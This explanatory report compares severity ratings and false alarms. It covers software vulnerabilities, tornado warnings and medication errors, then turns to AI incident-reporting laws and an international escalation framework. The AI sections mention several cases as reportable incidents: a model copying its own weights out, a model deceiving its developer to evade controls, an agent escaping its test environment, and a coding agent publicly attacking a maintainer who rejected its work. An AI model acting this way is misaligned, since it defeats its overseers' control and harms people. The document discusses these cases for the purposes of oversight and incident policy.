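Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* counted about 239,000 flaws with a CVSS score, and 50.7% of them scored 7 or more, which is high or critical. Attackers used only about 6% of these high-scoring flaws in the following 30 days. A team that treated every high score as a warning of an attack that month would have had a false alarm ratio of 94%, close to the 95% in the earlier invented example of base rates.

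High scores still carry some information. They covered 74.6% of the flaws that attackers used that month, whereas a random half of all flaws would have covered 50%, so attackers were nearly three times as likely to use a flaw scoring 7 or more as one scoring less.

Looking only at the top of the scale does not help much. In mid-2026, a team patching every flaw that scored 9 or more would have had about 3,700 to patch, according to Cisco Talos (2026). Under EPSS, a score that estimates the chance of attack, 95% of those flaws had a chance below 5%. Only 32 had a chance of 50% or more, and CISA had already listed 25 of them.

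CVSS describes how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is, so a high score isn't wrong just because no one exploits the flaw. Defenders may also have prevented some attacks by patching quickly. Problems start when an authority ties a deadline to the score. An older CISA directive, BOD 19-02, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones, whether or not anyone was exploiting them.

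The share of flaws that attackers ever use is hard to estimate, and figures from two sources differ by a factor of about 20. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports figures from Google's threat researchers, and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports figures from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on attacks.

| Source | What the figure compares | Share |
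|---|---|---|
| Markovic, from Google's data | Flaws disclosed from January to August 2026 that Google saw attackers use | 0.23% |
| Garrity | Flaws first confirmed as exploited in the first half of 2026, old ones included, against flaws published in those months | 1.4% |
| Empirical Security | Flaws with recorded attack activity in a single month, against all scored flaws | 4 to 5% |

Google's figure is lowest partly because it covers flaws that were at most eight months old, so attackers had had little time to use them. Empirical Security's is highest because it counts every sign of activity against flaws of any age. None of the three figures measures damage, but by all three, the worst case does not happen for a typical high-scoring flaw.

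### How late the evidence runs

CISA is fairly quick to list new flaws. Kjoelen (2026), in *The KEV gap*, examined all 740 flaws CISA had listed since the start of 2023. For the 608 published in 2022 or later, the median time from publication to listing was 9 days, and CISA listed 48% of them within a week. The median has risen from 6 days in 2023 to 14 so far in 2026. In October 2025, Tenable found a similar median of 10 days but an average of 50, because CISA takes very long to list a few flaws.

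The other 132 flaws were older, typically about five and a half years old when CISA listed them. The flaw that the Conficker worm exploited dates from 2008, and CISA listed it in May 2026. These gaps arise mostly because attackers return to old software, so they are a poor measure of how fast CISA works.

Kjoelen counted the nine days from publication, and attackers may have started before or after that, so even this figure is not classification lag as defined earlier. SC Magazine reports that CISA adds flaws within 24 hours of receiving evidence. If so, the agency's processing adds about a day, and the rest is the time it takes for an attack to happen and for someone to notice it and tell CISA.

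Some of that delay comes when attackers are already using the flaw. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers had used 29% of the newly exploited flaws of 2025 on or before the day of publication, falling to 23% in the first half of 2026. Nucleus Security's *Exploited Before CISA KEV* reviewed 122 additions to CISA's list and reports eight confirmed cases of attacks before listing. CISA's criteria require that attackers have used, or tried to use, a flaw before it is listed, so the eight are best read as the cases with good public documentation.

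CISA's list leaves out far more exploited flaws than it adds late. In 2025 VulnCheck recorded 884 newly exploited flaws, while CISA added 245 to its list. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck watched attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against vulnerable machines it had set up, and only 12 of those flaws were on CISA's list. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in showing that the free government list is incomplete. Some of the difference is also deliberate, since CISA concentrates on software that matters to federal agencies and VulnCheck counts many add-ons for small websites. But an organisation that waited for CISA to confirm exploitation would in many cases have waited indefinitely.

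### A forecast as a third option

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also overseen by FIRST, is a statistical model that estimates every day how likely attackers are to use each flaw in the next 30 days. It follows neither the confirmed-evidence rule nor the worst-case rule. FIRST released the current version on 17 March 2025, according to Infosecurity Europe's *How Organisations Can Benefit from Integrating EPSS v4*.

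Empirical Security's *EPSS* describes how the model's developers tested it. They took the scores for 1 February 2025 and waited 30 days to see what attackers did. They compared the model with a policy of fixing every vulnerability that scores 7 or more on CVSS.

| Policy | Share of flaws to fix | Share of those that attackers used within 30 days | Share of all attacked flaws covered |
|---|---|---|---|
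| CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | About 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS, with the cutoff set to give similar coverage | 6% | 47% | About the same |

For 239,000 flaws, the workload falls from about 121,000 flaws to about 14,000 for roughly the same protection, and the false alarm ratio falls from 94% to 53%. Empirical Security helps run EPSS and sells services based on it, but FIRST publishes the scores, so rivals can check the result.

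Kjoelen ran a harder test, checking how often a flaw's EPSS score had passed 10%, a common threshold for paying attention, before CISA listed the flaw. It had in only 19% of cases. In 57% the score passed 10% after the listing, and in 23% it never did. The late rises are partly circular, because CISA's list is one of the model's inputs. When the score passed 10% before the listing, it did so 201 days earlier on average, which is a very useful warning for that minority of flaws.

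The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Empirical Security counts about 12,000 flaws under attack every month, but VulnCheck found only 884 newly exploited ones in all of 2025. So nearly all of the flaws under attack in a given month are old targets, and a model can do very well by predicting that attackers will keep exploiting them. Kjoelen tested whether the model could predict the start of the attacks, which is much closer to what an official has to judge when rating a new incident.

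### What AI has done to the load

The number of flaws to rate has grown quickly. Markovic reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Greig (2026) notes in *Google* that CISA had counted more than 67,000 for the year by September, and that experts projected 96,000 by its end. AI tools that search code for weaknesses are one cause, but submissions had already risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026).

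Early attacks have not increased as fast as the number of published flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to its comparison figures for 2024 and 2025. If half of new flaws still score 7 or more, scorers gave about 2,500 high or critical ratings in January and about 5,400 in August. The share of high ratings followed by an attack can therefore fall sharply even if nobody changes how they score. More careful searching for flaws would be enough to cause this severity inflation, without raters exaggerating.

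In 2025, NIST added scores and other details to nearly 42,000 flaws, 45% more than the year before (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Since 15 April 2026, NIST has automatically added these details only for flaws that are on CISA's list, in software the federal government uses, or in software it classes as critical. It aims to handle those on CISA's list within one business day. NIST now uses confirmed evidence to help decide which flaws get its worst-case score, although vendors can still supply their own scores.

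In Google's data, flaws found by AI tools appear more severe than other flaws. Half of them would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google's analysts rated only 39% of them low risk, compared with 69% of the others. The analysts think this is largely because researchers point the tools at sensitive systems.

So far attackers have not used flaws found with AI more often than other flaws. VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall rate. Fourteen is a small number and these flaws are new, so the rate could change. Attackers can also move fast. An AI agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, and Google saw a group of attackers using it within four days of the flaw's publication.

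Some of the new flaws do not exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog checked 55 entries from one software repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. All 54 had reached the US government's database, one with the maximum severity score of 10. A worst-case rule is vulnerable to such fakes because scorers rate a description, and a description can make an invented flaw sound severe. No attacker can use a flaw that doesn't exist, so CISA's evidence test would have kept the fakes out.

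In June 2026 CISA replaced both of its directives with one that combines the two approaches. CISA (2026) now bases patching priorities on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the exploited list, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Potential damage still affects the deadline but no longer sets it alone. For the most dangerous combinations, agencies must patch within three days and check for intruders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (2026). They may leave some low-risk flaws until a system's next major upgrade.

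### Tornado warnings

A security team that patches 94 flaws needlessly wastes time. A more serious worry is that people will stop responding after many false alarms. The best field evidence on this comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) tested whether US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 did more harm in areas with higher false alarm ratios. After accounting for each tornado's strength, the population in its path and other features, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

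They also found that false alarms had about as large an effect as warning time. Forecasters who warn more readily catch more tornadoes but also raise more false alarms, and by these estimates the gain and the loss roughly cancel. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties just by becoming more or less cautious, and would have to get better at predicting which storms would produce a tornado.

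This is strong evidence of a pattern, but the two economists did not observe whether anyone took shelter. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as the types of storms and housing they have, and a regression can only adjust for the differences it includes.

Later researchers asked people directly, with mixed results. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues surveyed residents of a tornado-prone region for *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015). People who thought the warnings were often wrong trusted the weather service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves, and that the public disagreed widely about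 what a false alarm is.

JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which reported four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they would take protective action or what they thought the ratio was. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were more common were somewhat more likely to take shelter.

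People who do not know their local false alarm ratio are unlikely to consciously distrust warnings because of it. The ratio might still affect their behaviour through habit or their neighbours' experience, or the casualty figures may partly reflect other differences between places. Lim and colleagues' surveys have a weakness too, because people may not do what they say they would do in a tornado. The evidence supports a moderate effect on casualties better than no effect or a public that ignores warnings altogether.

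The official ratio also differs from what residents experience. Until 2007 forecasters issued tornado warnings for whole counties, and a warning counted as a success if a tornado occurred anywhere in the county. Most people there would have seen nothing and could reasonably have remembered the warning as a false alarm. Similarly, if a national computer failure was real but affected only a few organisations, the others could reasonably remember its severity level as a false alarm.

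### The colour-coded terror alert

The US government used a much cruder warning system, the Homeland Security Advisory System, from March 2002 to April 2011. Its five levels were green ("low"), blue, yellow, orange and red ("severe"). The national level never fell below yellow. Officials raised it to orange five times in 2002 and 2003, and used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

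The public therefore saw only three of the five levels, and on most days the level was yellow. An official who lowered it to blue would have been blamed if an attack had followed, but nobody would have lost their job for leaving it at yellow. Nothing in the scheme countered this incentive, since officials did not have to publish a probability and levels did not expire.

In *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok (2005) compared crime in Washington on days when the terror alert level was yellow and days when it was raised to orange. Crime fell by about 7% on orange days, which they attributed to the extra police on the streets. To check whether the alerts had kept visitors at home, they looked at midday journeys on the city's metro and found no significant change. The police therefore responded to the higher level, while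 ordinary travellers seem to have carried on as before. This is limited evidence, from one city over 16 months, but it suggests that an inflated level may still affect people with instructions to follow long after the public has stopped paying attention.

The system that replaced it in 2011 was meant to issue alerts only for specific, credible threats, each with an end date. In 2015 the department added a "bulletin" for more general dangers and renewed it repeatedly for years. An expiry date forces officials to reconsider a warning, but they can still choose to renew it.

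### Experiments on false alarms

In an experiment, researchers can set the false alarm rate themselves, so other differences between places can't explain the results. James Bliss and colleagues (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten volunteers responded at roughly the rate at which their alarms were genuine, so people whose alarms were genuine half the time responded about half the time.

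Matching is a poor strategy when misses do serious harm. At the earlier 2% threshold, people should respond to every alarm from a system with a 95% false alarm ratio, because 5% of its alarms are real. Someone who matches would respond to only one alarm in 20 and miss 19 of every 20 severe events.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) studied a decision closer to an official's. Each night, participants saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice on whether to salt a town's roads, and decided whether to pay for the salt. If they did not and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. The experimenters varied how often the advice to salt was unnecessary from group to group.

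Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. Very low rates can do so because a system can usually avoid nearly all false alarms only by not warning about some nights that turn out icy. Within the middle range, a slightly lower false alarm rate made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice or how well they did.

Participants who were told the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Joslyn and LeClerc had used a similar task in 2012, in which salting cost $1,000 and the penalty was $6,000, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of frost was above about 17%. A person who is told to "salt the roads" on a night with a 20% chance of frost, and wakes to dry roads, may conclude that the advice was bad. If the forecast also gives the 20% figure, they should expect dry roads on four such nights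 out of five.

This is the most useful experimental result for an authority that uses a worst-case rule. Reducing false alarms a little means missing some events and may not improve compliance, whereas publishing a probability doesn't add missed events and seems to make people more tolerant of the remaining false alarms. However, the participants were playing for small stakes and received feedback after every night, which officials almost never get.

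In Roulston and Smith's model of warnings, low compliance alone does not justify waiting longer to warn. Speculative warnings do damage when people who have learned to ignore them also ignore well-founded ones from the same source, which is a reason to make the two kinds easy to tell apart.

### Whether raters agree

Ratings also lose their meaning if two people would give the same event different levels. To rate actual harm, a rater compares the record with the definitions. Potential harm is likely to cause more disagreement because the rater must also imagine what could have happened. If a nurse gives a healthy adult ten times the intended dose of a drug and nothing happens, one pharmacist may consider what the dose could have done to that patient, while another considers what it could have done to a frail patient in the next bed.

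Hospitals have tested both kinds of rating on medication errors. A widely used American index has nine categories, from A, for circumstances that could lead to an error, to I, for an error that may have contributed to a death. Most of the categories depend on what happened to the patient. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*, Ryan Forrey and colleagues (2007) asked health professionals to classify written cases. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, which researchers usually call "substantial". A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

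For potential harm, Bryony Dean and Nick Barber (1999) asked 30 doctors, nurses and pharmacists to score 50 medication errors from 0 to 10 by what the errors could have done to patients. In *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors*, they concluded that one person's score was not reliable enough, but that the average of four people's scores was. The usual standard is a reliability of 0.8. By the standard formula, the average of k raters has a reliability of

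R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of a single rater. If four raters are needed to reach 0.8, r is about 0.5. Roughly half of the variation in one person's scores then comes from real differences between the errors, and the other half from the person and from chance.

These results fit the expectation that potential harm is harder to rate, but they do not prove it. The two teams used different cases, scales and statistics, so a kappa of 0.61 is not directly comparable with a reliability of 0.5. Dean and Barber knew the outcome of 16 of the errors they studied, and for those the scores for potential harm tracked the actual harm well, even though the raters disagreed in detail.

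Julia Wunder and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS to score software flaws and found that they rated some aspects of common types of flaw inconsistently. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. CVSS has detailed written guidance on what counts as a reasonable worst case, but that guidance alone has not made ratings consistent.

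Knowing the outcome of an incident can also bias people's judgement of what led up to it. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Robert Caplan and colleagues gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of identical care but changed whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the injury was permanent, the share who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower. Raters who know that a near miss ended well may similarly underrate the danger. Nuclear and aviation authorities partly avoid this by setting the worst case according to the equipment or the type of accident, so that raters have less to imagine.

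### Rare and severe events

Forecasters have more data on software flaws than on most types of event. A model like EPSS needs data on thousands of attacks, and forecasters can test it again every month. Nobody can build such a model, or check whether its probabilities are right, for a type of event that has happened twice or never.

A long run of false alarms is also much weaker evidence than it seems. If none of n similar incidents had a severe outcome, the probability of one could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 incidents with a high rating and no disaster, the chance of disaster in the next one could be as high as 3%, which is above the earlier 2% threshold for escalating. Bringing that limit down to 2% would take about 150 harmless incidents, and few authorities see that many of one kind before the technology changes.

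The tornado studies don't transfer easily either. People in Oklahoma may receive several warnings in a year, each of which means a short time in a shelter. People couldn't form a habit of ignoring an alert that an authority had issued only twice in a decade, so they would judge it by whatever else they knew about the authority, including its minor alerts. A false alarm that emptied a city or shut down a major service for a week would also be far more disruptive than a short stay in a shelter, and people might remember a single one for years. The salt experiment and the alarm studies are a better guide to the staff of a response team, who see alerts every day and quickly learn on the job which ones to skip.

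Averaging several experts' ratings doesn't require data on past disasters, so an authority could do it even for an unprecedented event. However, four experts scoring an incident separately might take an afternoon. That is acceptable for the public record but far too slow for a nuclear plant, which has 15 minutes to rate an incident.

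## What AI incident rules count as severe

Few AI laws ask anyone to choose a severity level. Legislators have instead set a single threshold for which events a company must report. Under most of these laws, an event meets the threshold only if it has already caused harm, so these laws are closer to a pure confirmed-evidence rule than INES is.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a study of this duty, quotes the definition in Article 3(49). An incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

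- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, an incident counts as serious only if the harmful outcome has happened. A system that nearly kills a patient has not caused a serious incident, even if only luck saved the patient. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, but its definition of a serious incident does not include probability. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms that companies have no duty under the Act to report ordinary "incidents".

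The Act requires less certainty about the cause. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, a suspicion is enough. This suits a hospital that knows a patient was injured and wonders whether the software caused the injury, but not a developer that knows exactly what its model did and has no idea whether anyone was hurt.

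| Event | Latest date for the report, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The two-day limit is awkward. A disruption counts only if it is irreversible, but two days into a power failure the engineers may not know whether they can repair the damage. A provider that waits to find out will miss the deadline. If the power comes back and everything works, the event may never have qualified, however many people spent the weekend in the dark. (If someone died because of it, the provider would have to report the death.)

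The Act lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later, much as a country can issue a provisional INES rating. A provider also has a reason to report early, because it must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

The requirement for harm may have an exception. The Commission's draft guidance quotes a definition of widespread infringement that includes unlawful acts "likely to cause harm" to people in at least three member states. But the basic duty in Article 73 covers only serious incidents, so it is unclear whether a provider must report a widespread infringement that has not yet led to one. Gomez and colleagues treat fundamental rights as a partial exception too, but doubt that developers could apply that part of the definition. A developer would first have to list all the relevant legal obligations,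 then work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data.

The duty to report will probably bind almost nobody until the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting rules. But in July 2026 the European Union postponed the sections of the Act that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

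Even after that, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private company's recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays the same could therefore violate people's rights for years without anyone having to report it.

### General-purpose models in the EU

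The Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase that sets no number of days. The law firm also notes that the Commission has said a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

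Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. As under Article 73, a reasonable likelihood that their model was involved is enough to require a report. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that the Commission issued a matching form in November 2025.

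The code adds a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out. A company that has lost its weights therefore has to report the loss even if it doesn't know whether anyone has used them. Gomez and colleagues criticise the Act for requiring harm in nearly every case. They are right about Article 3(49), but the criticism applies less to companies that have signed the code.

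### California and New York

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). China's mandate requires companies to report illegal content to the government. In September 2025, California adopted SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

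Most of the events on California's list count only if they cause harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that the theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The one exception they found is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must still show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

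In California, developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Potential harm can therefore shorten the deadline, although it usually cannot make an event reportable.

The law reserves the word "catastrophic" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Gomez and colleagues worry about incidents below those thresholds, such as a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. They prefer the graduated thresholds in DORA, the EU's rules on computer failures in finance. Under DORA, a bank considers whether a failure affected more than 10% of its users or 100,000 clients, lasted more than 24 hours, reached two or more member states, or cost more than €100,000. A bank can check most of these criteria during the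 failure.

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to a worst-case rule. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered known cases of critical harm, but also events such as the theft or escape of a model's weights, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers had to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that made it reasonable to believe one had happened. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that moved it towards California's law and kept the 72-hour limit. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

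These laws differ widely, for example in how they treat the theft of a model's weights. The last column of the table covers a case where the developer is sure of the theft and knows of no harm from it.

| Rule | Must harm have occurred? | Certainty needed | Time limit | Stolen weights, no known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, with possible exceptions for infringements of rights | Reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm; suspicion in the case of a death | 2, 10 or 15 days | Probably not reportable |
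| EU code of practice | Not for serious cybersecurity breaches | Reasonable likelihood that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Reportable within 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | Discovery of a listed incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not reportable |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No, if a listed event showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reasonable belief that an incident had occurred | 72 hours | Reportable if it showed an increased risk |

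Nuclear operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency, and US federal agencies have an hour to report a cyber incident. Legislators who allow 15 days to report an AI incident are mostly thinking about oversight, so these reports are unlikely to help contain an incident that is still spreading.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Outside the statutes, several bodies have tried to find a term for events that do no harm. The OECD's scheme has been the most influential, and the European Commission aims to keep its guidance consistent with it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one in which the system "could plausibly lead to" the same kinds of harm. These resemble the harms on the EU's list, except that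 the OECD does not require a disruption of infrastructure to be serious or irreversible.

The OECD sets no probability threshold for "plausibly", so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether something is a hazard. Separating hazards from incidents is still useful because it records potential harm without treating it as actual harm.

The reporting form then partly undoes this. It has 29 questions, and one of the seven mandatory ones is about severity. The options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster, plus "other". This list mixes how bad an event is with whether the harm has happened. A flaw that could plausibly have killed thousands is a serious hazard, and anyone who reads the list as a ranking will place it below an incident in which a chatbot cost a customer £50. Separate questions about how bad the event is and whether the harm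 has happened would have avoided the problem.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates only the harm an event caused, using a five-level scale for each of 13 kinds of harm. Ten of these come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's taxonomy, and MIT's researchers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model does the rating. It agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, though two experts often disagree.

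On this scale a near miss rates Negligible in every category because it caused no harm. The scale also rates one incident at a time, so it doesn't capture harm that accumulates across many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation. It is a reasonable design for counting reported damage, but someone who used it to decide which events needed attention would overlook every near miss.

In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give voluntary guidance to companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. These actions "may or may not affect an external party". If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the actions as instructed, so the result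 is an ordinary security problem rather than a control incident.

The US agencies' guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. This is a much earlier point than most people mean by the phrase. If an agent gets out of its test environment and engineers stop it before it touches anything, an aviation investigator would call that a near miss, and under the OECD's definitions it is at most a hazard. The US agencies would count it as a full incident. Their near miss would be the earlier discovery that the agent could get out. Counts of near misses from different organisations are therefore not comparable, and a company can change its count a great deal by changing its definition.

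The agencies want developers to give severity scores to near misses as well as incidents. A scale of harm caused would give every near miss the lowest score, so developers who follow the guidance need some way to score what might have happened. There is no common method for this yet. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) The bulletin lists further work on monitoring, evidence collection and who is responsible for what, but it does not mention severity scores.

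### A framework with triggers that do not wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt so far to combine actual and potential harm in one procedure for AI. They wanted to know when an AI incident should prompt an international response. They began with 27 possible factors from AI regulation and fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria. They left out intent because investigators rarely know it in the first hours. They also didn't make the number of people affected a separate criterion, because it is part of the severity score.

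An assessor takes the criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights get out, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
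5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The possible results are "escalate", "alert" and "discard". Assessors immediately escalate any event listed under the third criterion and any harm at level 4 or above that is spreading across borders. An alert means that other countries should know about the incident or may need help. The seventh criterion breaks irreversibility into parts, which the EU does not do when it uses the word. Assessors consider whether anyone can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical systems, and return society to its earlier state.

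The third criterion is a list of pre-harm triggers, meaning types of event that officials escalate immediately whether or not they know of any harm. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require a country to notify the organisation of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. The country does not have to estimate how many people might die, because the governments that agreed the list had already decided that one case warrants notification.

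A trigger of this kind combines the two rules. Officials need solid evidence that the event occurred, and then they assume the worst about its consequences. This works well when the event is easy to verify and its consequences are not. Gomez and Machado warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a plain-language account of the project, that if the rules require proof of harm for events such as a theft of model weights, the chance to intervene may pass before anyone can prove harm.

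### Ten incidents

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents, nearly all from public records, and varied the details of each to see when the result would change. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

| Incident | Result | Main reason or circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
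| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Severe as a group |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Severe as a group |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Nobody identified the operator or the model |
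| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | A pattern across borders that was hard to reverse |
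| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | A pattern across borders that was hard to reverse |

The exposed Moltbook database mentioned earlier rated 2 to 3 out of 5 for actual harm and 4 to 5 for potential harm. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in as somebody else. Without the near-miss criterion, officials would have had to drop the case or exaggerate the harm.

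Two of the escalations are less convincing. When the researchers scored the Grok images and the psychological harm against the written scale, neither reached level 4 in any single category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add categories. The researchers still recorded both as passing the level 4 test after grouping the individual cases. That judgement is sensible, since thousands of abusive images an hour is plainly severe, but a stricter assessor could have followed the written scale and stopped at level 3.

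The ricin case exposes a weakness in the order of the criteria. Help with a biological or chemical weapon is an immediate trigger, but an assessor considers the triggers only after deciding that AI was a cause. Nobody had confirmed that the accused had used AI, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so the incident failed at the first step. The framework doesn't require proof of harm but can still exclude an incident because AI's role is unproven, whereas the EU Act requires harm but accepts a likely cause. If a developer has a plausible weapons case but patchy records, the incident could fail to qualify as severe under either.

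Whether the school shooting counts depends on how the rules define a cause. The OECD's form lists "failure to act" as one way an AI system can be related to an incident, so someone could plausibly record the shooting there.

Psychological harm raises a further difficulty, because it has no beginning or end. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Gomez and colleagues propose treating such harm as banks treat fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. A developer could report when the share of users at risk rises above a set baseline. This would need agreed definitions and continuous measurement, neither of which exists at present. The figures OpenAI and Anthropic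 have published cover overlapping but different problems, at single points in time.

### How often the triggers would misfire

These ten cases don't show how many false alarms the framework would raise. The researchers chose incidents to cover the main types of risk, and most of the ten had already attracted public attention because something had gone wrong. Measuring a false alarm ratio would require a sample of events that looked alarming at the time, including those that turned out not to be serious, and developers hold most of the records of such events.

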